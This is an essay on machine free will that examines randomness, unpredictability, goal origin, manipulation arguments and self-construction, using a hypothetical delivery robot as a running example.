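Suppose the delivery robot normally lists three options, but one time in ten a random generator adds "hand the parcel to another robot", which scores 0.9. Starting from exactly the same state, the robot hands the parcel over with probability 0.1 and charges with probability 0.9. If the generator is truly random, R2 holds even given the robot's exact state at the start. R3 also holds, because the robot always picks the option with the highest score, so chance can never make it wait when a better option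 is on its list.

This satisfies both requirements as Farnsworth states them, but it is not clear that the robot has gained much control. Whether its list includes handing over depends on chance, and once the list is complete, only one action can follow. The robot has two possible futures only because its list is sometimes incomplete. A robot that listed the fourth option every time would do better and have only one possible future. Random generation makes sense for an agent that can't consider everything, but its value then lies in the options it finds.

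Sanchis objects that two-stage models are too permissive, because a chess program satisfies them by generating moves and picking the best. McCarthy, whose deterministic theory Sanchis counts among these models, would not have objected, since he was willing to ascribe a little free will to chess programs.

Briegel places his projective simulation near the two-stage models but gives chance a larger role. He agrees that random action is not free. Adding randomness to a program only turns the agent from the slave of a deterministic program into the slave of a random one, a phrase he credits to the physicist Sandu Popescu. Memory alone doesn't free the agent either, because an agent that merely replays its experience is bound by its past instead of by the present stimulus.

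According to Briegel, it matters where the randomness occurs. Randomly changing the connections in a logic circuit will probably make it compute something meaningless, but if an agent randomly varies episodes it has already lived through and evaluated, most of the variations will still be relevant, and it can try them out in simulation before it acts. He calls the result self-generated because the process takes place entirely within the agent's memory.

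This is a good account of how chance can make an agent inventive. It is less convincing as an account of choice, because in projective simulation the random walk also determines the agent's final action. In the door game, a defender that had succeeded three times by going left would still go right one time in five if it didn't reflect. It would have no reason to go right, though Briegel would call this spontaneity.

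Briegel relies on quantum physics to guarantee that the randomness is real. The neurobiologist Brembs (2013), in *Flashback*, welcomed the proposal and compared it with his own view that brains amplify tiny disturbances into variable behaviour. He thinks it doesn't matter whether these disturbances are quantum events or ordinary noise. That is surely right for inventing new moves, where a pseudorandom generator would work as well, and only someone who wants the future to be physically open needs real randomness.

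### A random second choice

Sanchis puts chance at the end of the decision process. In his model, an agent has free will if, having made a predictable choice, it can immediately make another one at random. His example is an agent that has to travel up to ten kilometres. It drives if it is raining, cycles if the sky is grey and walks if the weather is nice. On a sunny day it decides to walk, but a "switch" may then reopen the decision. If so, the agent picks at random among driving, cycling, walking and staying where it is, which represents a veto on the original choice.

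This solution excludes the chess program, but it seems worse than the problem. If the delivery robot decided to charge and its switch then made it pick at random, it might sit at the roadside with the parcel, and its owner would send it for repair. Sanchis says that the switch is triggered by "influences" partly or completely unknown to the agent, such as an intuition or a change of mood. If these influences give the agent a reason to reconsider, it should evaluate its options again rather than pick one at random. If they don't, both the reconsideration and the new choice are accidents.

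Sanchis considers the reverse order, in which a random choice comes first and the switch may then activate the rational one. He rejects it because influences would control whether the agent behaved coherently. But influences also control this in his own model, where the agent behaves coherently only if the switch stays off.

### Decisions that no general method can predict

According to List, both Sanchis and an earlier paper by Krausová and Hazan, *Creating Free Will in Artificial Intelligence* (2013), relate free will to unpredictability. A random generator is one source of unpredictability, but a deterministic program can be hard to predict too.

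Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, models "deciders" as Turing machines that receive a question and answer yes or no. If they may take as long as they like, Turing's proof about halting shows that no program can work out for every decider and every question whether an answer will come and what it will be. Real decisions have deadlines, so Lloyd adds a version in which silence after a time limit *T* counts as "no". In outline, the argument is as follows:

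1. Suppose a program *F* can always work out, within the time limit, how any decider will answer any question.
2. Number the deciders. Build a new one, *G*, which takes a number *k*, uses *F* to find out how decider *k* answers question *k*, and gives the opposite answer.
3. *G* also finishes within the limit, so it is one of the deciders and has a number of its own.
4. Give *G* its own number. *F* predicts *G*'s answer, and *G* gives the opposite one, so *F* is wrong.

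Any general method of prediction must therefore sometimes take longer than the decider does. A machine can still work out the kind of answer *G* gives in roughly *T*² steps, but by then the decision has already been made.

Lloyd concludes that even a deterministic decider cannot know its decision without in effect going through the whole process, and that this is why we feel free. The theorem supports a weaker conclusion, because it rules out a fast method that works for all deciders but allows fast methods for particular ones. For example, anyone who knows the delivery robot's three scores can predict its choice by finding the largest.

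Lloyd's "Turing test" consists of four questions that a system asks itself. Is it a decider? Does it decide by a process that a computer could simulate? Can it model its own behaviour and that of other deciders, at least in part? Can it predict its own decisions? A system that answers yes to the first three and no to the last is likely to believe that it has free will. A thermostat fails because it is a simple finite automaton that cannot model itself. Lloyd thinks a phone's operating system could pass if somebody adds memory whenever it needs more. The test concerns only the belief in free will, and a simple device wired to answer "yes, yes, yes, no" would pass by cheating.

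In *Free agency and determinism* (2021), Krumm and Müller propose a condition that requires more than being hard to predict. They call it "computational sourcehood", which roughly means that nobody can reproduce a process's behaviour without representing the structure of the process itself. This connects prediction with the demand that an agent be the source of what it does. If every successful predictor must contain a version of the agent's deliberation, the deliberation cannot merely accompany the behaviour.

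Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth (2012) make a more radical proposal in *Uncomputability and free will*. They identify free will with uncomputable dynamics, whereas for Lloyd each decider follows a computable procedure and only the problem of predicting deciders in general is uncomputable. On their view, no program could have free will or even simulate it. But they add that experiments generally cannot demonstrate free will of this kind, which leaves little reason to think that people have it.

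### Undecidability and finite memory

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, argues that the future of every truly autonomous system is partly undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer certain questions about it in all cases. He calls an agent autonomous if its internal states do not depend only on its immediate input, it generates actions from its own internal logic, and it can both read from and write to its environment. He then argues that such an agent, if it can pursue arbitrary goals, can simulate a universal Turing machine, with its internal states as the machine's states and the environment as the tape. Whether the agent will ever reach a certain state is then undecidable, just as it is undecidable whether an arbitrary program will ever halt.

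To build the simulation, Azadi chooses a decision rule for the agent that matches the universal machine's, which the definition does not require. This shows that some agents that fit the definition are universal, but a robot with a few internal states and a fixed rule for delivering parcels also fits the definition and need not be universal.

A further problem is that undecidability requires unlimited memory. Azadi's own first lemma states that questions about the behaviour of finite automata are decidable. For example, a deterministic robot with 10,000 states and surroundings with 1,000 have 10 million combined states, so they must return to an earlier one within 10 million steps and then repeat the same cycle. We can find out whether the robot will ever visit a certain charging point by running the system for that many steps. Azadi obtains unlimited memory by letting the agent write on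 an unlimited environment, and he lists finite resources among the limitations of his framework.

This is little practical help in predicting a large computer, because one gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of about 8 billion possible states, too many to run through. But that only makes prediction impractical, and Azadi wants undecidability, "rather than mere complexity", to separate autonomous systems from the rest. Undecidability also concerns what a system will *ever* do. Whether the robot charges at the next step is decidable even with unlimited memory, because we can run it for one step.

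Undecidability also does not single out agents, because a universal computer has it whatever program it runs. Azadi denies that AI systems can have genuine agency, however complex they are, so he needs conditions beyond undecidability to exclude them. *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (2026) discusses his argument and Krumm and Müller's but does not infer agency from computational hardness.

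### Predictable choices

List denies that a free choice must be unpredictable. He dislikes alcoholic drinks and always orders a non-alcoholic one at restaurants. His friends can predict this because they know his preferences, but he still has a choice each time he orders. People are often predictable because they act for reasons that others understand.

Lloyd gives a similar example that counts against his own view. For years he had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe, where he studied the menu for a long time and then ordered the same half plate of chile rellenos. Until he chose, he felt that anything was possible, but his wife always knew what he would have. She needed no general method for predicting deciders, and it would be odd to say that her knowledge made his choice less free.

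Others still see some connection between unpredictability and free will. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson grants that the two are not the same but tends to regard "Knightian" unpredictability as necessary for free will. This is uncertainty to which we cannot assign probabilities, unlike the fall of a fair die, so it avoids the objection that free choices would be mere dice rolls. But this requirement makes freedom depend on what an outsider could find out, and the delivery robot would weigh its options the same way whether or not anybody could read its memory.

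A complete forecast is more disturbing than a friend's guess about a drink. Lloyd imagines a computer that simulates your brain faster than your brain works and shows you your decision before you have made it, which he finds demoralising. In response to a similar worry about brain scans, Brembs argues that a predicted decision would still be ours because our brains would still be making it. The scans he discusses predicted a choice between two options with about 60% accuracy. To get the right answer, Lloyd's simulation would also have to reproduce how you weigh the considerations, so its success would be evidence that your reasons mattered.

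The information needed to predict an agent matters. If the owner's override makes the delivery robot charge whenever its battery is below 20%, an observer needs only the battery gauge to predict when it will charge. To predict the original robot in new conditions, the observer needs to know its estimate of the hill and the value it gives to a late parcel. Both robots are perfectly predictable, but only the original is predictable because of how it evaluates its options.

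## Where the goal comes from

The delivery robot charges partly because it values a late parcel at 0.8, a figure an engineer chose. The robot acts on its own evaluation, using criteria that somebody else set. Farnsworth's R5 requires an internally generated goal, which the agent itself sets and maintains. Whether a machine can have such a goal depends on what "internally generated" means, and the phrase has at least four senses.

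### Stored, derived, learned or originated

In the weakest sense, a goal is internal if the agent stores it and applies it without consulting anyone. The robot meets this condition once the engineer types in the figure.

An agent may also derive a goal from a higher one. Suppose the owner earns $10 for each parcel and refunds $2 if it is late. A robot that aims to maximise the owner's income can work out that a late parcel is worth 0.8 of an on-time one. If the refund rises to $4, the robot lowers the value of a late parcel to 0.6, and with its battery at 15% it now sets off at once.

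The agent may instead learn the goal from experience. A robot could start with an arbitrary penalty for late parcels and adjust it after each delivery based on the customer's rating. Two robots with the same program would end up with different penalties if one delivered to offices and the other to suburban homes.

In the strongest sense, the agent alone originates both the goal and the criterion it used to arrive at that goal.

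| Goal | Stored inside | Derived from a higher goal | Learned from experience | Originated by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed: the figure 0.8 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Trained: a value learned from ratings | Yes | Yes, from the goal of high ratings | Yes | No, an engineer chose ratings as the reward |
| Evolved: a bacterium's attraction to glucose | Yes, in its chemistry | No, it helps the bacterium reproduce, but the bacterium did not work this out | No, natural selection shaped it in earlier generations | No |

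The evolved goal does no better than the programmed one in any column, and the trained goal does better than both. This is awkward for Farnsworth's view that organisms have internally generated goals and today's robots do not.

Training can also leave an agent with a goal that nobody chose. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) discusses "mesa-optimizers", parts of a trained system that pursue an objective other than the one its designers specified. Such a goal does not belong to the designers, but this doesn't make the agent its author, just as a person isn't the author of a phobia caused by a childhood accident.

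### Objective function and master function

Farnsworth distinguishes the objective function, which scores the outcomes, from the goal, a rule that picks a point on that function. That point is usually the maximum, but need not be. Two robots could both score outcomes by battery level, while one tries to get the level as high as possible and the other tries to keep it at 60%.

In an organism, the objective function represents what he calls the master function. He defines a function as a process in one part of a system that influences a process in the larger system containing that part. A receptor contributes to steering, steering contributes to feeding, and so on up to the master function, which is the function of the whole organism. For a single-celled organism, this is to produce as many cells as possible by surviving and reproducing. In an animal, the master function belongs to the whole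 body, and a line of cells that multiplies without restraint causes cancer.

For the delivery robot, the same chain continues beyond the machine. The battery gauge contributes to planning, and planning contributes to deliveries, but the deliveries contribute to the owner's business.

However, the master function explains why an organism has its goals and is not itself a goal that the organism uses. Farnsworth says that the selector in a living free-will machine would maximise lifetime reproductive success. As far as anyone knows, no animal predicts its lifetime reproductive success. Animals respond to hunger, pain and warmth, which guided their ancestors well enough. People who use contraception clearly evaluate their options by something other than the number of their descendants. Farnsworth grants that humans may seem to no longer follow the biological master function, though he suspects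 that sociobiology shows otherwise. If R5 concerns the criterion an animal actually uses to select, the relevant goal is the animal's hunger, and only the history of its species connects that hunger to reproduction.

### Counting the levels

Farnsworth illustrates will-nestedness with the controller that steers a bacterium. A receptor in the membrane detects the concentration of glucose. Below a threshold, the bacterium swims in search of more. At or above the threshold, it tumbles at random for a time that it measures with an internal clock. Two settings, α and τ, govern this behaviour, and τ determines how long the tumbling lasts. The goal is to maximise the objective function, which is the glucose concentration that the bacterium experiences.

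The bacterium can pursue this goal freely but cannot choose how to pursue it, because α and τ are fixed, so its *N* is 1. If it could adjust both settings according to its own plan, *N* would be 2. For example, it might search less persistently whenever swimming used more energy than the extra sugar supplied.

This might not be a choice of goal. A bacterium that adjusted α and τ would search differently and stop at a different point, but it would still seek glucose. Farnsworth describes deep freedom as the freedom to choose one's objective function. To have it, the bacterium would have to be able to give up glucose for something else.

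Two levels are also easy to build. For example, a heating system has two levels if it sets its own target temperature according to the price of electricity. Farnsworth accepts this, since he says the second level requires no new kind of computation, but he would exclude the heating system because it does not construct itself. He thinks *N* is probably at least 2 in every animal with a limbic system (a group of brain structures involved in emotion), and so in most or all vertebrates.

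The count depends on the mechanism as well as the behaviour. The income-maximising robot first turns the refund into a value for late parcels and then uses that value to score its options. An engineer could merge the two steps into one formula for every late delivery:

score = chance of success × (1 − refund/10)

With a 95% chance and a $2 refund, this gives 0.76, as before. Both versions always act alike, but only the first contains a separate value that an engineer could change without changing the refund. Farnsworth counts levels by the objective functions that an agent's structure embodies, so the first version has two levels and the merged version has one.

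### Wanting to want something

The idea of two levels comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who introduced "second-order volitions" in 1971. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as drink whisky, while a second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves you to act. In Farnsworth's example, someone is free to drink a whole bottle and wants to, but thinks of the consequences and resists the desire. If alcoholism had taken over, they would still be free to drink but no longer free to determine what they willed.

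Frankfurt held that only human beings have second-order volitions. Farnsworth disagrees and thinks we can assign any autonomous agent an order of volition, whether zero, one, two or higher.

But putting one objective function on top of another does not amount to endorsing a desire. In the heating system, the higher level sets the target and the lower level follows it, so the system never has a target it rejects. The drinker, by contrast, has a desire and wants it not to prevail.

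We can get closer by adding a fault to the income-maximising robot. Suppose its value for late parcels sticks at 0.3, although a refund of $2 still implies 0.8. At 15% charge, charging first now scores only 0.29, so the robot sets off uphill with a 40% chance of failure, even though charging first would serve its higher goal better. Now suppose its self-model represents the stuck value as an error, and the robot works around it by charging early, before it faces that choice. A drinker who keeps no whisky in the house does something similar. To do this, the robot would need to represent its own goals as well as its battery and the hill, which is more than *N* = 2 requires but is still computation.

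Even then, we need a reason to side with the higher level. The philosopher Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt in 1975 that a second-order desire is just another desire, and that being about a desire gives it no special authority. The robot's goal of maximising income is higher because an engineer put it there, and we could just as well say that the owner's goal has lost to a fault. *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2016) quotes Gerald Dworkin's definition of autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to identify with them or change them in the light of higher-order preferences and values. This describes the drinker well, but it leaves open where the higher-order preferences came from.

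### Where the chain of goals ends

Farnsworth asks where the goal comes from in his own hierarchy. He argues that an agent that wilfully chooses an objective function needs a higher one to compare the alternatives. This is Strawson's regress, with objective functions in place of principles of choice. An actual agent has only finitely many levels, so its highest objective function came from chance, selection or design, not from the agent's choice.

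He applies this to human beings too, since we inherited our highest goals. He thinks no agent is ultimately free, but agents can still be free, and one with more levels can be more deeply free than another.

Judging a goal by its own standard does not stop the regress, because most goals pass that test, including any that a brainwasher might install. If the delivery robot used the owner's income to decide which goal to have, it would normally keep its current goal, because a robot that stopped caring about income would earn less. Søvik (2022), in *How a non-conscious robot could be an agent*, imagines people who could change at will what feels good to them. Any motive for making such a change would be one they already had, and a robot with a single overriding goal would have no motive to replace it.

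Another possibility is that goals have no top level. Søvik describes somebody who enjoys sweets, puts on weight, feels better after eating less and gradually stops wanting sweets so much. The same person might later decide that worrying about weight was making life miserable. Each desire can be revised in light of the others, and none ranks above the rest. This seems to describe people better than a hierarchy of objective functions does. Even without a highest goal, though, the person still began with desires they did not choose.

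*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) uses the term "proxy teleology" for systems whose criterion of success comes from outside, however well they reason. It calls for a system that selects its own successor purposes. Its architecture would determine which new purposes were admissible but not which one it adopted. The paper describes this as underdetermination, not arbitrariness. This does not escape the regress. If something in the system favours one admissible purpose over the others, we can ask where that preference came from. Otherwise, the system selects its purpose by chance.

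Farnsworth's conclusion that freedom has degrees is reasonable, but *N* is a poor measure of them. A heating system with five price formulas stacked on one another would have a higher *N* than most animals. The number of its goals an agent can revise, and the kinds of reasons that can lead it to revise them, seem more important.

### Evolved and designed goals

Farnsworth lists both selection and design as sources of the highest goal, so he cannot use origin alone to explain why a bacterium has a goal of its own and a Mars rover does not. He took the diagram for his chemotaxis example from engineers who designed the same controller for a molecular robot with parts made of DNA. Although evolution set α and τ in the bacterium and a designer sets them in the robot, the two have the same objective function, the same goal and an *N* of 1.

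Designers have purposes and evolution does not, but a designed goal need not serve only somebody else. The delivery robot's goal does, but an engineer could also build a robot whose only goal was to keep itself running, and this goal would serve the robot at least as much as the engineer. A goal can also be the agent's own even if it was shaped to serve somebody else. Breeders shaped the sheepdog's urge to herd for the benefit of farmers, and we still regard the urge as the dog's own.

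Designers can also keep control of what they make. The delivery robot's owner can change 0.8 to 0.6 at any time, whereas natural selection cannot reset the goals of a living bacterium. This difference is important, but it concerns who can change the goal now. An engineer could give up that ability by removing the robot's receiver.

The regress therefore removes the contrast in where goals come from. The remaining difference is organisational closure, on which Farnsworth rests his case. Unlike the rover, a bacterium builds and maintains the structure that embodies its goal. The requirement then adds something to R5 that no program could supply merely by computing goals.

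### Agents that set their own goals

Engineers have built learning agents that choose their own goals. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) call an agent "autotelic" (from the Greek for "self" and "end") if it learns to represent, generate, select and pursue its own goals. They define a goal as a pair (*z*, *R*), where *z* is a compact code for the goal and *R* is a function that measures progress towards it. For the delivery robot, *z* might be a position on the map, and *R* might increase as the robot gets closer.

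The agent starts with an empty memory, a set of possible goals and a rule for sampling from them. It then repeats the following cycle:

1. It observes its situation.
2. It samples a goal.
3. It acts on a policy that takes the goal as an input, and stores what happens.
4. It relabels some of its past attempts with other goals. If it was trying to reach the post office and ended up at the station, it can treat this as a successful attempt to reach the station.
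5. It calculates its own rewards, using *R*.
6. It updates its policy. More advanced agents also update their codes for goals, their reward functions and the sampling rule.

Sampling rules often favour goals on which the agent's performance is changing. Colas and colleagues value a goal at (1 − *SR*) × *LP*, where *SR* is the agent's current success rate on that goal and *LP* ("learning progress") is the size of the recent change in that rate, up or down. The table applies the rule to four goals for the delivery robot.

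| Goal | Earlier success rate | Present success rate | Learning progress | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the top of the hill | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.080 |
| Dock at night | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| Dock in daylight | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Climb stairs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot will mostly practise the hill, where it is improving, and docking at night, where it is getting worse. It will largely ignore docking in daylight, which it has mastered, and stairs, which its wheels cannot climb, so an observer might think it has interests and gets bored.

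The designer still fixes a great deal. In the simplest autotelic agents, the designer supplies the codes, the set of possible goals and the reward functions, and the agent chooses only which goal to practise next. In most of the work that Colas and colleagues survey, engineers defined the goal space, for example as the positions in a maze, with distance as the measure of success. Some agents learn their own reward functions. Others build their goal space from situations they have already met, so their goals can only be variations on those situations. The IMAGINE algorithm goes further by recombining the language of earlier goals, so an agent that knew "lift the red ball" and "push the blue cube" could set itself the goal of lifting the blue cube.

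In all of these systems, something still has to determine which goals are worth having. For the robot in the table, it is the formula for learning progress, which the robot did not choose. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, observe that in such methods an engineered signal or generator still defines progress. Among more recent systems, *HERAKLES* (2025) takes the goals and their reward functions as given and focuses on mastering them efficiently. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) has a language model propose its own tasks, but instructs it to do so and to be curious.

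An autotelic agent can store, derive and learn its goals, but the criterion it uses to choose them does not come from the agent itself. Children likewise did not choose to be curious. Learning progress plays much the same role in the robot as evolved curiosity does in a child.

Whether an agent selects its own goals can depend on where we draw its boundary. Before each round, a mechanism in the game-playing program Agent57 sets the balance between the game's rewards and rewards for exploring. Its developers treated this mechanism as separate from the agent. Colas and colleagues point out that if we count it as part of the agent, the same program becomes autotelic, meaning that it selects its own goals.

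### The manipulation argument

If an agent's highest goal comes from a designer, the agent may seem no freer than a person under hypnosis. Philosophers developed this thought into an argument against compatibilism, and others have since applied it to robots.

Derk Pereboom's version concerns a man called Plum, who kills somebody for selfish reasons. In the first of four cases, neuroscientists induce his selfish reasoning just before he acts. In the second, they program him to reason selfishly from the beginning of his life. In the third, a strict upbringing makes him selfish, and in the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. In every case, Plum endorses his desire and responds to reasons, so he meets the usual compatibilist conditions. Most people would excuse him in the first case. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between any case and the next, and concludes that Plum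 is not responsible in the fourth either. The delivery robot is most like Plum in the second case.

Alfred Mele's "zygote argument" makes the designer more remote. As Søvik presents it, a goddess in a deterministic universe designs a fertilised egg so that the person it grows into will kill a particular victim on a particular day. If this person isn't free, it is hard to say why someone who grew from an identical egg produced by ordinary causes would be.

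Hakli and Mäkelä use another of Mele's examples. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but, after years of reflection, values many other things more. Their dean has Beth secretly brainwashed into having Ann's values. Beth now enjoys working all day and, on reflection, fully approves of her new life. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although the two are now psychologically alike in every relevant way. An agent's autonomy therefore depends on its history. Both women have the same number of levels, so *N* does not distinguish between them.

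Hakli and Mäkelä argue that robots would not be responsible even if they had consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their values. On Mele's account, a value is compelled if the agent's psychology prevents the agent from shedding it and the agent did not arrange this itself. This applies even if the agent never had other values, as when a devil creates somebody with values that are impossible to shed. Without some objective, such as a reward function, a learning robot would have no motivation to do anything, including learn. Engineers install that objective and the robot cannot shed it, so whatever the robot learns is based on a compelled value. Hakli and Mäkelä defend the same conclusion in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019). Popa's *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* also argues that AI systems cannot be responsible,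 because they depend on the human goals and values in their design.

An obvious objection is that genes and upbringing determine people too. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that the kind of determination is what matters. But they weaken this answer by also saying that the source of compulsion need not be an agent. Evolution could then compel values just as an engineer could. Most people, for example, cannot shed their aversion to pain.

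They might reply that people can at least shed most of what they start with. They imagine a soldier's son who adopts his father's values and becomes a mercenary, then grows uneasy about the killing and ends up a peace activist. They doubt one could tell such a story about a robot. But the son presumably grew uneasy because of something he had kept all along, such as sympathy for others. An autotelic robot can likewise abandon one goal after another while keeping whatever drives its learning. The son and the robot may differ greatly, but the difference looks like one of degree.

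### Replies on behalf of designed agents

*Designing responsible agents* (Gudmunsen, 2025) argues that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility. A compatibilist can accept that the person from the goddess's egg is free, because the goddess's plan leaves this person able to deliberate and respond to reasons exactly as the naturally conceived one does. We may feel otherwise because the goddess used somebody to commit a murder, but we can blame both the goddess and the person she used.

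Søvik gives the libertarian reply that no goddess could guarantee the murder in an indeterministic world. On this account, robots start out unfree, as babies do, and form themselves as their memories begin to influence their choices. We should blame the designer at first, and the robot once it has begun to change itself. The idea that freedom develops gradually is persuasive, but it is less clear what indeterminism contributes. A robot that had the same experiences in a deterministic world would have the same memories and use them in the same way.

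Sekatskaya offers a compatibilist way to distinguish manipulation from mere determinism. A digital agent would have a stable "personality frame" of reasoning abilities, preferences and higher-order goals. A change the agent makes to itself is free if it comes from within and fits this frame. If developers overwrite its values without its consent, they manipulate it. Beth's new values fail the test because they did not develop out of her old ones. A robot that began with an engineer's values and revised them by its own reasoning would pass, much like people who outgrow their upbringing.

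This test handles Beth's case well, but not those of the devil and the goddess, who give an agent its first values before there is a frame to violate. Sekatskaya has to treat those values as only a starting point, like genes. It is also hard to say when the starting point ends. She thinks an AI system can acquire something like a moral sense through training by human feedback, but that forcing such training on a system that can already respond to reasons is partly manipulation. Since developers train a system in many small steps, there may be no definite moment at which the training becomes partly manipulation.

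The distinction is still useful, as even the delivery robot can illustrate. Suppose the owner wants the robot to take late deliveries more seriously. The owner can overwrite 0.8 with 0.6, or can raise the refund to $4 and let the robot work out the new value from its goal of maximising income. The robot then behaves the same way in either case. But in the second case it changed the value because it had a reason to, and it would have kept 0.8 if the refund had stayed at $2. Somebody also installed the goal of maximising income, as an incompatibilist will point out, but people too reason from goals they did not originate.

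## Whether the agent must build and maintain itself

The delivery robot's owner could give up all control over it and leave it to revise its own goals. Farnsworth would still deny it free will, because people built the robot and it cannot build or maintain itself. His argument has four steps:

1. Free will has to belong to a definite entity, so we need to know what is part of that entity and what is not.
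2. A casing or a skin does not settle this. The agent needs a boundary of control, which means that the information controlling it does not depend on anything outside.
3. A system has such a boundary only if it has organisational closure, so that its parts and processes produce and maintain one another.
4. Present robots lack organisational closure, so they have no self that could have free will.

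Farnsworth calls a system with organisational closure a "Kantian whole", following the biologist Stuart Kauffman. The idea comes from Kant, who held that an organism as a whole and its parts exist by means of each other.

The Mars rover has its own power supply and computer, but it fails this test because people built and programmed it. If we count the rover and its design team as one system, the building and programming happen inside it, and Farnsworth says this larger system seems to pass.

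But suppose the team disbands and the rover goes on exploring. If closure depends on where the controlling information originally came from, the rover alone still fails, but so does a bacterium, which inherited its genes and chemistry from its parent. If closure depends on who supplies that information now, the rover passes. To distinguish the bacterium from the rover, Farnsworth needs the further fact that the bacterium, unlike the rover, constantly makes its own parts.

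### Causal loops

Farnsworth first tries to define the boundary by cause and effect alone. In his definition, one thing causes another if its state strictly determines the other's state. He then takes the "transitive closure" of this relation, which links *x* to *z* whenever *x* determines *y* and *y* determines *z*, and repeats this until there are no more links to add. Everything linked in this way counts as part of one object. Since the closure contains every causal link, he concludes that nothing outside the object is causally related to its parts.

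The problem is that every relation has a transitive closure, so this procedure draws a boundary only where there are no further causes to include. The delivery robot's boundary would have to include the hill, the customers and the owner, and a bacterium's would include the sugar and water around it.

Farnsworth (2018), in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, gives a stricter version that requires a causal path from every part to every other part. This excludes the hill, which affects the robot without the robot affecting it. But simple machines also contain such loops. In a heated room, the temperature flips the thermostat's switch, the switch turns the heater on or off, and the heater changes the temperature. Likewise, the delivery robot's battery level influences its decision, and a decision to charge changes the battery level.

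In his 2017 paper, Farnsworth concedes that he has not proved that a causally autonomous system must have made itself, though he thinks this gap may not be serious. He then narrows the condition to self-construction.

### Molecules that make one another

His example of self-construction is the autocatalytic set, a group of chemical reactions that satisfies two conditions. Each reaction must have a catalyst within the system, a molecule that speeds up the reaction without being consumed. The reactions must also be able to build all the system's molecules from a "food set" of raw materials in the environment.

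Suppose the food consists of molecules *a* and *b*. Two *a*'s can join to make *aa*, with *bb* as the catalyst, and two *b*'s can join to make *bb*, with *aa* as the catalyst. Once slow, uncatalysed reactions have produced a little of each, the two products keep each other's production going. If a chemist supplied the *bb* and the system could make only *aa*, the set would not be closed.

An autocatalytic set needs something to hold it together. A cell makes its own container and is therefore "autopoietic", or self-producing. Jaeger (2023) describes how this works in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*. The cell's metabolism produces proteins and lipids. The proteins fold into working shapes only in the right internal conditions, which the cell maintains by controlling what crosses its membrane. The same metabolism produces the membrane and its transport proteins.

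| System | What it produces or maintains | What it gets from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Whirlpool | Its own form | Water and energy |
| Autocatalytic set | Its molecules and the network of reactions | Raw materials, energy and a container |
| Living cell | Its molecules, the network and the container | Raw materials and energy |
| Mars rover | Its battery charge and position | Its parts, assembly, program and goal |

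In his 2018 paper, Farnsworth gives the whirlpool as the usual example of organisational closure, because the interactions of its parts alone produce its form. Nobody thinks a whirlpool makes choices, but Farnsworth claims only that closure is necessary for free will, and his argument depends on the kind of closure found in cells.

### What closure adds to computation

The set of *aa* and *bb* has no free will either, because it cannot represent or compare possible futures. Farnsworth holds that free will belongs only to a closed whole and results only from how the whole organises information. He deduces that will-nestedness, his measure of the depth of free will, must be "purely computational in nature".

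Closure and computation therefore have separate roles. Two delivery robots could have the same program, the same score for each option and the same number of levels of goal-setting, even if one came from a factory and the other grew from simple components and replaces its own parts. On Farnsworth's account, computation is necessary for free will but not sufficient, so only the robot that grew could have free will. He leaves open the possibility that engineers will one day build such a robot.

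If the computation does all the comparing and selecting, closure can only determine whose choice it is. Farnsworth also offers closure as an answer to Strawson's Basic Argument, because an agent that constructs itself is at least the cause of its own form. But Strawson's argument requires the agent to have chosen, for reasons, how it is, and a bacterium makes its enzymes without choosing them.

The same is true of larger organisms. *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency* (Potter, 2025) concludes that the evidence does not support well the claim that developing organisms actively and purposively control their own development, if that claim is taken literally. An embryo builds itself without deciding what to become, so self-construction does not stop Strawson's regress.

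### Signals and causes

An agent must perceive its surroundings without letting them control it. In Farnsworth's account, transducers make this possible by carrying information from one medium to another. For example, a receptor in a cell's membrane changes shape when a particular molecule binds to its outer end, which affects the chemistry inside the cell although the molecule stays outside. Farnsworth reasons that a force acts only within its own medium, so the outside force has no direct effect on the other side. Only a correlation gets through, which the agent can treat as a signal. He therefore says that sensors make an agent's responses optional.

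The 2018 version is more careful. Farnsworth says that a transducer separates information from the strength of the force that carries it, and he compares this to switching on a lamp by remote control. The signal is much too weak to light the lamp and works only because an engineer designed the circuit to respond to it. In a different circuit, the same signal might start a fan.

This is right about what determines a signal's effect, but the signal is still a cause. The signal and the lamp's present state together determine its response, as with the delivery robot's battery gauge, so the lamp has no options.

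A thermostat also has a transducer, such as a metal strip that bends and opens a switch as the room warms. It even has what Farnsworth calls a goal, because its set point is specific information that the device embodies. Yet its response to a given temperature is no more optional than the lamp's. Farnsworth (2017) also says that the transducers of human artefacts do the same job as an animal's senses, so the argument could not separate organisms from robots even if it worked.

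Potter and Mitchell (2022) accept part of this objection in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, which attempts to explain in scientific terms how a whole organism can cause its actions. They grant that a barrier keeps out some influences but does not stop the rest from determining what happens. They add that an agent must be active on its own, so that inputs adjust what it is already doing. In the human brain, task-specific activity typically amounts to only 1–2% of the background activity in the relevant areas.

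Endogenous activity of this kind makes an agent more independent than a transducer. A computer can have such activity too. If the delivery robot spends the night simulating routes, its response to the first order of the morning will depend on the results of those simulations as well as on the order.

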